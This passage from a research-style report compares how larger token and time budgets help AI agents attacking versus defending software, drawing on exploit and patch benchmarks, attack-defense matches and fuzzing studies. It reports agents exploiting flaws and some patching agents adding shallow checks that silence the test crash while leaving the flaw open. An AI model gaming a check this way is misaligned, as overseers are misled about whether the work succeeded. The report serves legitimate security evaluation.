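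The plateau probably has more to do with when agents stop. A run ends as soon as the agent submits an answer, right or wrong, so raising the turn limit doesn't help an agent that has already submitted a wrong one. GPT-4o typically used 9 to 11 turns when the limit was 15.

Giving the agents another try did help. Wu and colleagues let three models retry a question up to twice and kept the best result. Here each agent also saw three worked examples in its prompt:

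| Model | Reward, one try | Reward, up to three tries | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.563 | $0.24 → $0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.274 | 0.423 | $0.016 → $0.036 |
| o3-mini | 0.250 | 0.378 | $0.075 → $0.197 |

Spending two to three times as much raised the reward by 50% to 60%. These models are old, but the gains are far larger than any on investigation in the Splunk replay. However, the evaluator used the correct answers to decide when to retry and which result to keep. A real security team wouldn't have those answers, so it would probably gain less from the same spending.

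Better evidence can help an investigator as much as a bigger budget. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the security software's alerts, without the raw logs, its reward in single tries rose from 0.260 to 0.459. This supports Kassianik and colleagues' view that an investigator's success depends heavily on finding the right records. However, part of the gain comes from the test's design, because Wu and colleagues wrote the questions from those alerts.

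### Patching from $5 to $25

Tests of patching agents usually set a single budget. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), for example, stops its agent after 100 steps or $3. Shen and colleagues tested several budgets by letting three agents spend up to $25 on each of PatchBench's 213 repairs and grading the code after every $5 spent.

| Scaffold and model | Solved at $5 | Best result up to $25 | Tasks that used up the $5 |
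|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% | 8.9% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% | 5.6% |

Codex reached its best result at a cap of $15 and did no better at $25. With five times the money, agents solved at most five more tasks. At $25, no agent ran out of money on more than 1.4% of tasks, so a higher cap would have affected very few of them.

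These agents failed mainly on tasks they appeared to have finished. They received one input that crashed the program and could test their patches against it. At $5, Codex failed on 87 tasks, and in 81 of those its patch stopped the original crash but failed the evaluators' stricter checks. In about half of the 81, the patch only added a check near the point of the crash, leaving other routes to the same flaw. Once the crash was gone, the agent had little reason to continue. An attacker without a flag has clearly not finished, so it is more likely to keep going until the budget runs out.

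The sweep leaves out the low budgets, where extra spending probably matters most. Testing all 11 agents in the study cost about $6,500, or less than $3 per task on average, so $5 was already a generous cap. In *Vul4Py* (2026), a test of repairs to Python programs, asking a model directly for a patch was cheap but seldom worked. Agents that could run the program, see which tests failed and revise their code did much better, at 26 to 150 times the cost. *Vul4Py* compared two methods rather than a range of budgets, but it suggests that patching success rises steeply over the first few dollars and then flattens.

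### Threat hunting at a fixed limit

Threat hunting means searching for signs of an intrusion that nobody has pointed out. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of the malicious events, without guiding questions or hints. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of those events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every type of attacker behavior in the test. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 types, and the other four models did not reach it for any.

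An evaluator who used this test instead of Splunk's questions would find that almost all current models do far worse at defense than at attack. The test is much closer to what a security team faces at the start of an incident, when it doesn't know how many malicious events there are or whether it has found them all.

Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports results from the same benchmark for 11 models, each limited to 50 database queries per hunt. Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% of the events at $0.19 per run, GPT-5 found 2.24% at $1.07, and Opus 4.6 found 4.49% at $17.98. Opus 4.6 cost about 95 times as much per run as Gemini 3 Flash and found about three times as many events. Each price belongs to a different model, so the figures don't show what any one model would find with a larger budget. Some models also declared the hunt complete before using all 50 queries.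 A higher limit would not help them unless the scaffold also made them keep searching.

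## Contests and paired tasks run at a single budget

Kassianik and colleagues matched the budgets for attack and investigation, but the two tasks were otherwise unrelated. Other researchers have tested attack and defense on the same machines or the same flaws, but at only one budget.

### Twenty-three matches of fifteen minutes

Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, with Claude Sonnet 4 as attacker and defender on both teams. With two teams per match, there were 46 machines to attack and defend. Attackers gained access to 13 of them (28.3%), and defenders patched at least one flaw on 25 (54.3%). If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193).

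That calculation treats the 46 teams as independent, which Balassone and colleagues argue makes the test conservative. But the two teams in a match guarded identical machines, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both defenders patched something or neither did. A permutation test that counts each match as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence for the defenders' lead is weaker than reported.

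Twelve matches were draws, and in nine of those neither team captured a flag or lost any of the points awarded for keeping its services available. In ten of the eleven matches with a winner, the teams had equal flag points, and the one with more availability points won. The platform's score therefore mostly measured how well defenders avoided breaking their own machines. On the machine Anglicus, neither team broke in or patched anything, yet the two teams kept only 0 and 40 of their 200 availability points. Balassone and colleagues report that defending agents often changed settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote login.

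### Different scoring rules for the same matches

The table below applies several definitions of success to the same 46 machines. The last two rows come from counting the study's match results and are not comparisons the study itself makes. An attacker needs administrator rights to capture the root flag but not the user flag.

| Side | What counts as success | Machines | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
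| Attack | Captured the user flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attack | Captured the root flag | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defense | Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense | Patched a flaw, and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense | Did both, and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |
| Defense | Nobody got in | 33 | 71.7% |
| Defense | Nobody got in, and services stayed fully available | 18 | 39.1% |

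The time limit is 15 minutes in every row, so the budget can't explain the differences. If gaining access counts as a successful attack, defense leads by 26 points under the loosest of the study's three definitions of successful defense and trails by 13 under the strictest. If the attacker has to capture the user flag, defense is slightly ahead even under the strictest definition.

The lack of a statistically significant difference under the two stricter definitions doesn't show that the sides are equal. Under the strictest definition, the 95% interval for attack's lead over defense runs from −3.6 to 29.7 points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for attackers. Balassone and colleagues therefore go too far when they say, in a shorter version of the study, that their results "directly contradict" claims of an AI advantage in offense. They also suggest in that version that language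 models are built to recognize patterns rather than create new attacks, which would favor defense. The matches can't test that explanation because the defender also had the administrator's password, which alone could explain its higher score.

A machine's owner would probably care most about the last row of the table, but that rule also gives defenders credit for attackers' failures, since 11 of those 18 machines had no patch at all. The number of patches is a poor measure of protection too, because it gives credit for work that may not have protected anything. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 patched machines (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). Patching may still have helped, since some attackers got in before the patch, and an obvious flaw is easier both to patch and to exploit.

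### How a longer match could change the result

The time limit probably affected most teams. Of the 43 teams with a recorded active time, 37 worked for at least 12 minutes. The prompts warned both agents that time was very short and told attackers to use the quickest methods.

A short match can hold attackers back because the agent has to scan the machine, find a flaw, exploit it, locate the user flag and then gain administrator rights, in that order. One attacker found a way to gain those rights but captured no flag. The defender can read the vulnerable code immediately, and under the loosest rule it needs only one patch.

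But defenders also need time if they have to keep attackers out. On a machine called Opera, one defender found and patched three flaws, and the opposing attacker failed to exploit them. The other defender found one of those flaws only after an attacker had used it to get in. Haste can also lead to bad repairs, and 14 of the 25 patched machines lost some availability points.

In a longer match, the number of machines attackers had entered and the number defenders had patched could rise but not fall. To overtake the defenders under the loosest rule, attackers would have to enter at least 13 more machines, even if defenders patched no others. That is plausible, since attackers still had 33 machines left to enter after 15 minutes.

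The strictest rule leaves defenders less room to improve, because they can't undo an intrusion or lost availability. After 15 minutes, only 18 machines could still count as complete defenses, including the seven that already did, so the defenders' success rate could not exceed 39.1%, while the attackers' could keep rising from 28.3%. To overtake attackers, defenders would have had to cleanly patch at least seven of the other 11 machines before anyone broke in. This assumes the first 15 minutes would go the same way in a longer match, although agents that expected more time might have paced themselves differently.

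The teams had equal time but used different amounts of computing, with no matched token limit. Input tokens ranged from about 61,000 to 567,000 per team and averaged about 285,000, while output tokens averaged about 16,000. Recorded costs ranged from $1.39 to $11.87 per team and totaled $194.21. The model provider's rate limits slowed some agents, and people sometimes had to redirect stuck agents, so the 15 minutes don't measure purely autonomous work.

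### Which curves the match logs could give

Researchers could plot success curves from the existing matches if they had complete logs with accurate times. The curves would cover attackers' first access and flag captures, and each defender's first discovered flaw and first patch. A curve for the stricter definitions would also require the platform's record of every availability check, because the platform awards availability points at only two moments in a match. Balassone and colleagues recommend that future work analyze the time to each event for both sides.

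These curves would stop at 15 minutes and cover only the cases where both sides have equal time, which form the diagonal of the success surface. The logs can't show how an attacker with 15 minutes would do against a defender with five, because the attacker spent the rest of the match after the fifth minute facing the defender's later patches. Leaving those patches out of the analysis doesn't change what the attacker faced, so a fair test of that pair of budgets needs new matches.

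The published data also don't allow separate token curves for attack and defense, because the study reports tokens for each team rather than each agent. Some printed log excerpts repeat the same time and token total for events that must have happened at different moments. One lists the team's total for the whole match at the point where an attacker starts its first scan. The full logs may be more accurate, but an evaluator would have to check them before using tokens as the budget.

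*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) extends the format to 20 minutes, with a model called alias1 playing against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. Each team again has an attacker and a defender, but the results are wins, ties and losses for each model. They suggest which model is better at the two jobs combined, not whether attack or defense is ahead. In both sets of matches, attackers and defenders get the same amount of time.

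### Exploiting and patching the same flaw

Even on identical machines, the attacker and defender may work on different flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having agents exploit and patch the same 40 flaws. The flaws come from 25 real open-source systems, and people had earned rewards, known as bug bounties, for reporting or repairing them.

One of the systems, Lunary, let a user delete a project belonging to another organization. In the exploit task, the agent gets the bug report, a user's login and a script that checks whether the attack worked. It succeeds by logging in as one user and deleting the other organization's project. In the patch task, the agent gets details of the flaw and must repair the code. A successful agent added a condition so that users could delete only their own organization's projects. The evaluators then ran their own exploit against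 the patched version and checked that the software still worked.

Agents had up to three attempts at each task, with one submission per attempt, and stopped after their first success. Zhang and colleagues built five of the agents themselves and limited them to 50 model calls per attempt. The other three were commercial coding agents, which had no call or token limit and ran until they ended the attempt themselves. The costs in this table are totals for all 40 tasks, and those for the three coding agents are estimates.

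| Agent | Exploit | Patch blocks the exploit | Patch also passes function checks | Cost, exploit → patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 100% | 87.5% | $40 → $82 |
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 47.5% | 97.5% | 90.0% | $34 → $45 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 32.5% | 97.5% | 90.0% | $15 → $21 |
| Custom, o3-high | 37.5% | 50.0% | 35.0% | $196 → $298 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 85.0% | 50.0% | $5 → $29 |
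| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 72.5% | 45.0% | $10 → $37 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% | $63 → $66 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 65.0% | 50.0% | $20 → $46 |

If a patch only has to block the exploit, defense leads for all eight agents. If the software also has to keep working, attack leads for three of the five custom agents, but only by one to three tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. The coding agents still lead on defense by 30 to 57.5 points, which is much too large to be chance.

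The function checks allow no partial credit. On the flaw with the largest repair reward, $7,621, the custom GPT-4.1 agent blocked the exploit and passed 75 of the 76 tests in one group, but failed the task. Its successful patches were worth $4,420 in total. The custom Claude 3.7 agent repaired this flaw, and its patches were worth $11,285, although it solved only four more tasks than the GPT-4.1 agent.

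### Whether the limits affected BountyBench

The 50-call limit may have reduced the number of flaws the custom agents patched. When the custom GPT-4.1 agent tried to repair that same flaw, it used dozens of commands in repeated failed attempts to apply its changes to the code. More calls might have allowed some patches like this one to succeed, and a few more successes would erase the custom agents' small leads on attack.

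Better tools may matter more than a higher limit. With the same o3-high model, attack led by 2.5 points in the custom scaffold, while defense led by 42.5 points in Codex CLI. Codex CLI also had no call limit, so the budget changed along with the scaffold. But its patching runs cost an estimated $45, compared with $298 for the custom agent, so higher spending is unlikely to explain defense's larger lead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the coding agents' success at patching largely to their file-editing tools.

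Extra calls also wouldn't help an agent that stops too soon. In 20 of its 27 successful exploit runs, the custom Claude 3.7 agent tested its attack before submitting it. In one of those 20, it found that its account could not create the data the attack needed, so it rewrote the attack to work without that data. The custom Gemini agent wrote a similar script for this kind of task but submitted it without testing. The Codex CLI agents refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, which may have lowered their exploit scores.

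All the agents were limited to three attempts per task, and they used all three on every task they failed. More attempts could narrow the gap between defense and attack for the coding agents, because these agents had already solved about 90% of the patching tasks and had more room to improve on exploits. But they would have to succeed on nearly every exploit task for attack to overtake defense.

A spending limit would change the comparison. Zhang and colleagues could separate costs by task only for the five custom agents. For these agents, total cost divided by the number of successes was 1.2 to 5.8 times as high for patches as for exploits. The difference was largest for GPT-4.1, at about $1.45 per successful patch and $0.25 per successful exploit. With equal budgets, the attacker could therefore afford more attempts than the defender.

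### Finding the flaw first

The exploit and patch scores apply to flaws that both sides already know about. *BountyBench* also has a detection task, in which the agent must find a flaw and write an exploit for it, and success rates ranged from zero to 12.5%. An attacker or defender that had to find the flaw first would therefore succeed much less often than in the exploit and patch tasks.

A hint about the type of flaw nearly doubled the total reward value of the flaws that the eight agents found, from $9,700 to $18,705. These totals count a flaw once for each agent that found it. Zhang and colleagues compare the hint to a larger computing budget, because there are fewer than 1,000 recognized types and an agent could try them one by one. With the hint, each agent cost about $3.30 per task on average, so trying 1,000 types would cost around $3,300 per task, more than the reward for reporting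 nearly any of the 40 flaws. An agent that started with the most common types could spend far less. Either side could use this search, so a larger detection budget doesn't by itself favor attack or defense.

### Smart contracts and the opposite ranking

EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, applies the same three tasks to smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploits, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives figures from the benchmark's first release, in which GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and patched 41.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%.

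Attack is about 30 points ahead here, whereas defense led by at least that much for *BountyBench*'s coding agents. The two benchmarks differ in the model, the software and the information that agents receive, so the reversal isn't evidence that attack gained on defense between 2025 and 2026. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, the exploit and patch tasks use smaller sets of flaws than the detection task, so the three scores don't all cover the same flaws.

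The information a model starts with may explain much of the low patching score. The original EVMbench paper, quoted in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on patching when told which mechanism was broken. That is higher than the newer GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exploits, so a hint to the defender may be enough to change which side leads.

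Errors in the benchmark are probably too few to explain the gap. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found at least four flaws labeled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. Four such errors out of 120 could change a score by only about three points, though OpenZeppelin also reports other problems with the method.

OpenAI gives no time limit, token limit or cost in its announcement, so readers can't tell whether the budget held either side back. It reports that agents do best at exploitation, where they have a clear reason to continue until they have drained the funds. When looking for flaws, they sometimes stop after finding one, so a larger budget may help attackers more than defenders here too.

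## Prices, deadlines and the dispute over outspending attackers

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026), Drew Breunig argued that if Claude Mythos Preview keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays, defenders must use more tokens to find them than attackers will. He based this on AISI's test of the model on "The Last Ones", which allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Breunig priced this at $12,500 per run, or $125,000 for all ten, and saw no sign of diminishing returns.

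Breunig compares this to proof of work, in which cryptocurrency miners compete through computation. He doubts that cheaper tokens would help defenders, because the market value of an exploit determines what attackers will pay. An attacker willing to spend $100,000 can buy eight runs at $12,500 each or almost 1,200 at $85, and the defender has to keep up either way.

AISI's results support only a weaker claim. The range has a deliberate route to the goal, so it can't show whether an agent would keep finding flaws in software that someone has already searched. Progress at every budget is also compatible with steeply diminishing returns, as on AISI's narrow tasks, where each gain required about twice the budget of the one before.

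### What a run costs

Breunig's figure works out to $125 per million tokens, far more than others have paid. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that used 526 million tokens, at a cost of $1,785.60, on 40 challenges from AIxCC, a US government competition in automated security. That is about $3.39 per million tokens. The table compares this rate with Breunig's estimate, AISI's costs and two list prices.

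| Model or system | Cost of 100 million tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $12,500 | Breunig's estimate, April 2026 |
| FuzzingBrain V2 | $339 | Total spending, May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $240 | List price, 95% input, no discounts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | AISI's runs on a cyber range |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | AISI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Luna | $12 | List price, 95% input, no discounts |
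| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | AISI's estimate |

The table doesn't show how fast prices have fallen, because every row is a different model or system. Much of the gap between Breunig's figure and the others probably comes from his method. Providers charge little for the old text that an agent rereads, and $125 per million tokens looks like a price for newly written text. His estimate would be right only if Mythos cost about 147 times as much per token as Opus.

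Finding flaws can be cheap too. FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 AIxCC flaws, at about $50 each. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a test copy of the institute's own research platform. One model found a five-step route from an ordinary researcher's account to other users' data for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. These figures don't show how much it would cost to find the next flaw. The four that FuzzingBrain V2 missed might cost far more than $50 each to find, or might be impossible to find at any budget.

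### The case for a ceiling

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied to the proof-of-work comparison in April. A miner who keeps computing will eventually find a valid answer. A model that repeatedly searches the same code takes different paths at first, but it runs out of useful ones. After that, Sanfilippo argues, further runs add nothing because the model's intelligence is the limit.

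His example is a flaw in how the operating system OpenBSD handles selective acknowledgments (SACK), which tell a sender what data has arrived. To see the flaw, a model has to connect three facts: the code doesn't check the start of a range, a number can overflow, and the program can then enter a branch with a null pointer, which should never happen.

Sanfilippo reports that weak models he tried on this code sometimes pointed to the missing check or the overflow because such code often has problems, without seeing how the faults combined. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report a flaw, because they invented fewer problems but still couldn't understand the real one. This was an informal test on one flaw, with no success rates, and no number of failures can prove that a model would never succeed. Still, the test gives evaluators a reason to require a working exploit before they count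 a flaw as found.

### Both views in one formula

Researchers met a similar problem earlier with fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until something breaks. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, treat each input as an independent draw. The same formula can describe independent runs of an agent. If flaw *i* has a chance pᵢ of turning up in any one run, the expected number of different flaws found in *n* runs is

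S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Breunig's argument requires many flaws that each have a small but positive chance of being found, so that the curve keeps rising. Sanfilippo's argument implies that any given model has no chance of finding some flaws, so the curve reaches a plateau that only a better model can raise.

The formula also gives the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about. If both sides use the same model, a defender with *d* runs misses flaw *i* with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵈ, and an attacker with *a* runs finds it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵃ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all flaws gives

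flaws known only to the attacker = S(a + d) − S(d)

A hypothetical program has eight flaws. Two have a 10% chance of being found in each run, two have 1%, two have 0.1% and two have 0.01%. The attacker and defender make the same number of runs. In the version with a ceiling, the model can never find the last four flaws.

| Runs by each side | Flaws each side finds, no ceiling | With ceiling | Known only to the attacker, no ceiling | With ceiling |
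|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The versions with and without a ceiling on what the model can find are almost identical at ten runs, so a test of that size couldn't settle the dispute. Without a ceiling, equal spending hardly changes the attacker's position until the rarest flaws start to run out. With a ceiling, a defender who pays for 1,000 runs has found nearly everything the model can find. Those runs cost $85,000 at $85 each and $12.5 million at Breunig's price, so cheap tokens help the defender far more if there is a ceiling. But an attacker with a better model may still find the four flaws that the defender's model can't.

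Under Breunig's assumptions, a defender who spends slightly more than the attacker is also only slightly safer than one who spends slightly less. If the curve rises by *k* flaws with every tenfold increase in runs, the attacker can expect to find k × log₁₀(1 + a/d) flaws that the defender has missed, where *a* and *d* are the attacker's and defender's numbers of runs. With *k* at 2, that is 0.6 flaws when the budgets are equal, 0.08 when the defender has ten times as many runs, and 2.1 when the attacker does.

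Three measurements would help to separate the two views:

- Run one model thousands of times on the same code and count the different flaws it confirms. A plateau supports Sanfilippo if a stronger model then finds more.
- Give a weaker model a hundred times the budget of a stronger one, and check whether it finds the same flaws.
- Repair everything a model has found, then attack the repaired program at several larger budgets, first with the same model and then with a better one.

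Existing results partly support both sides. Most of AISI's curves were still rising at the largest budgets, which fits Breunig's view, but some cheap models stalled partway through the simulated network, as Sanfilippo would expect. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens, so ability and spending seem to reinforce each other.

### What carries over from fuzzing

Böhme and Falk ran two widely used fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time. With more machines, the fuzzers found the same flaws much sooner. On a set of 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines needed less than a minute to expose what one machine exposed in 5 hours 40 minutes. But the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new flaws found in a fixed time, so each new flaw might take twice as many machines as the last. Böhme and Falk simulated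 the larger groups of machines by compressing the timing of long runs. The simulations ignored the overhead of coordination, so real groups would do worse.

They illustrate the result with a company that fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines for a month, a hundred times its usual number, and fixes the five critical flaws it finds. Under their law, an attacker with a hundred times as many machines as the company used that month would find at most five more. They also put the chance that an attacker with only twice as many finds a new flaw at about 15% or less, which looks too low. Doubling is 15% of a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so if the hundredfold increase finds five flaws, doubling should find 0.75 on average. If flaws turn up independently, the chance of finding at least one is then about 53%.

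The same pattern should appear when an evaluator restarts an agent without memory and the flaws vary widely in difficulty. The gap between known and new flaws probably carries over too, since an agent that has read a published patch knows where to look. The exact rate may not, because an agent can read the code and follow a lead within a run, and a new model changes the odds for every flaw.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models that difference mathematically. In its scenarios, simple fuzzers stop finding new flaws after a few months, while more creative searches still find them after ten years. These results depend on assumed parameters, but they suggest that better search could delay the plateau for a long time.

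Two sides with the same number of fuzzing sessions could also get very different results, depending on how they divide those sessions among software projects. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated ways of assigning extra sessions, which used from about 92 to 680 sessions per flaw. The strategy that used the most sessions per flaw also had its extra sessions lead to a flaw most often, because it assigned so many of them.

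### Why equal spending isn't equal search

Defenders can search their software for vulnerabilities before attackers have access to it. Breunig expects software teams to follow writing and reviewing code with a "hardening" stage, in which agents look for exploits until the budget is spent. When the code is private, the owner can also search it directly, while an outsider may have to probe the running program.

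However, taking advantage of source code can require a lot of human work. In AISI's exercise, reading the source produced the most reports of serious flaws, but experienced engineers found that many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit. This method was the easiest to set up, but sorting the reports made it take the most human time, which a token budget doesn't count.

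Defenders can also pool their spending. Willison (2026), commenting on Breunig's argument, points out that all users of an open-source library benefit from the tokens spent on securing it. If 1,000 companies each contribute $100, they fund a $100,000 search for vulnerabilities that perhaps none of them would have paid for alone. But an exploit for that library may work against all 1,000 companies, so an attacker can justify spending more on it, a complication Breunig acknowledges.

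Attackers have the advantage of choosing their targets, and they may need only one flaw. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who tries to maximize total profit across many victims rather than break into a particular one. If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds against one target in 200, trying 1,000 targets costs $10,000 and produces five successes on average, or $2,000 per success.

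Zhuo and colleagues argue that this makes small, neglected systems worth attacking. Recent figures on cryptocurrency theft fit that prediction. PeckShield, a company that tracks such thefts, counted 16 hacks in January 2026, about 40 a month from April to June, and 50 in August, according to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's. zkSecurity attributes the rise in hacks to falling costs, but it sells AI audits, and the counts don't show whether the attackers used AI.

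### Organizations that leave fixes unused

Murphy and Stone argue that most companies can learn little from the balance between well-funded attackers and defenders, because these companies don't use the defenses they already have. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations". They note that only 40% of UK businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies like these tend to increase spending after a successful attack.

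A defense can fail even when a fix is available, as happened at the credit agency Equifax. In March 2017, the maker of a web tool that Equifax used announced a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax began patching at once but missed an old application. Attackers got in that May, and Equifax did not notice for 76 days. The attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems.

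The WannaCry attack of the same year, which caused more than $4 billion in losses, came two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. Spending more tokens on finding flaws would not have helped the victims, though an agent that tracked down unpatched machines might have. Murphy and Stone predict that cheaper attacks will reach many companies that attackers have so far overlooked. Their prediction doesn't depend on whether Breunig or Sanfilippo is right about new flaws.

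### Time as a separate budget

Spending more on tokens speeds up some steps of a defense much more than others. Suppose it takes 10 days to find a flaw, 3 to write and test a patch, and 87 for a typical customer to install it. If agents do the first two steps ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 days to about 88. An attacker who works from the published patch does not have to wait for customers to install it.

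The 87-day figure comes from Poireault (2026), *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, and is the median time to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. For other flaws, the median was 107 days. Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so patching may have sped up since. Customers of Synack, a security testing company, made repairs faster. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that their average fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Companies that pay for such testing probably patch faster than most.

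Attackers are also getting faster by some measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports on data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of these flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. For flaws exploited that early, even instant patching at publication would not have prevented the first attacks.

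The delay can be much shorter than the median. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven. Google's researchers, who reported the case, suspect that most of the recent growth in exploitation involves flaws that were already public, and that AI may help attackers turn patches into exploits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google treats confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

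Finding more flaws has not led to a matching increase in attacks. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws with Mythos, had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to entries in the public catalog of flaws. The rest may still be real flaws, since cloud providers, for example, often fix AI-found flaws in their own systems without publishing an entry. Cloud providers also don't have to wait for customers to install a patch, so extra tokens can shorten their response much more than that of vendors who do.

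The VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity thinks the evidence so far favors defenders. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit eventually but warns of a dangerous transition. In a briefing, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is more pessimistic about patch cycles designed for human attackers, citing an average of under 20 hours from discovery to exploit. According to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026), however, that figure may be less relevant than it looks.

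If Sanfilippo is right, early access to a better model could be worth more to defenders than a larger budget. Moody's cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. Suppose a software maker takes 60 days to find and fix its flaws with a new model, and its customers take the median 87 days to install the patches. Half of the customers are still exposed after 147 days, almost five months, which is longer than a four-month lead but within a seven-month one. Attackers may not have to wait for an equally capable model, because they can use the patches released on day 60 to locate the flaws.

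## How to design and report a two-sided budget sweep

A test can measure whether extra spending helps attackers more than defenders if it varies both budgets and sets the two agents against each other. Researchers who compare fuzzers have faced a simpler version of this problem, in which two tools compete and the budget is time.

### A precedent from fuzzing

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, ran two fuzzers, AFL and its newer variant AFLFast, on several programs, usually at least 30 times each. On the program nm, with one set of starting files, the median AFLFast run had found four crashes after six hours, and no AFL run had found any. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 crashes to 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so AFLFast would have looked better in a six-hour test and AFL in a 24-hour test.

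Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found time limits ranging from about an hour to weeks, mostly given without a reason. They recommended running fuzzers for at least 24 hours and plotting performance over time, since the same runs also give the results for every shorter limit. They also found that the number of crashes was a poor measure of the number of flaws. In one program, nine fixes dealt with all 57,142 crashing inputs that a standard method had counted as distinct. As the budget grows, one side may therefore overtake the other in crashes found without overtaking it in flaws found.

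Researchers followed the advice about time more often than the advice about statistics. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 later fuzzing papers. Of these, 56% included at least one 24-hour experiment, but 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Some papers that used a test had too few runs for it to work. With three runs per fuzzer, every run of one would beat every run of the other by chance 10% of the time, so even that result can't be significant under the usual test.

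### Counting the runs

Suppose an evaluator has 30 systems for a defender to protect and an attacker to break into. Each side is tested at four budgets, say 0.4, 2, 10 and 50 million tokens, which makes 16 pairs of budgets. Running a live contest five times for every system and budget pair takes 30 × 16 × 5 = 2,400 contests, or 4,800 agent runs.

The evaluator can avoid most of these runs if the defender finishes its work before the attack begins. The defender hardens each system five times with the largest budget, which takes 150 runs. The evaluator saves a copy of the system whenever the defender's spending reaches one of the four budgets, which produces 600 frozen copies. The attacker then attacks each copy once with its largest budget, for another 600 runs. The evaluator replays those attacks at the three smaller caps to fill in the rest of the grid.

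| Design | Defender runs | Attacker runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live contest at every pair of budgets | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
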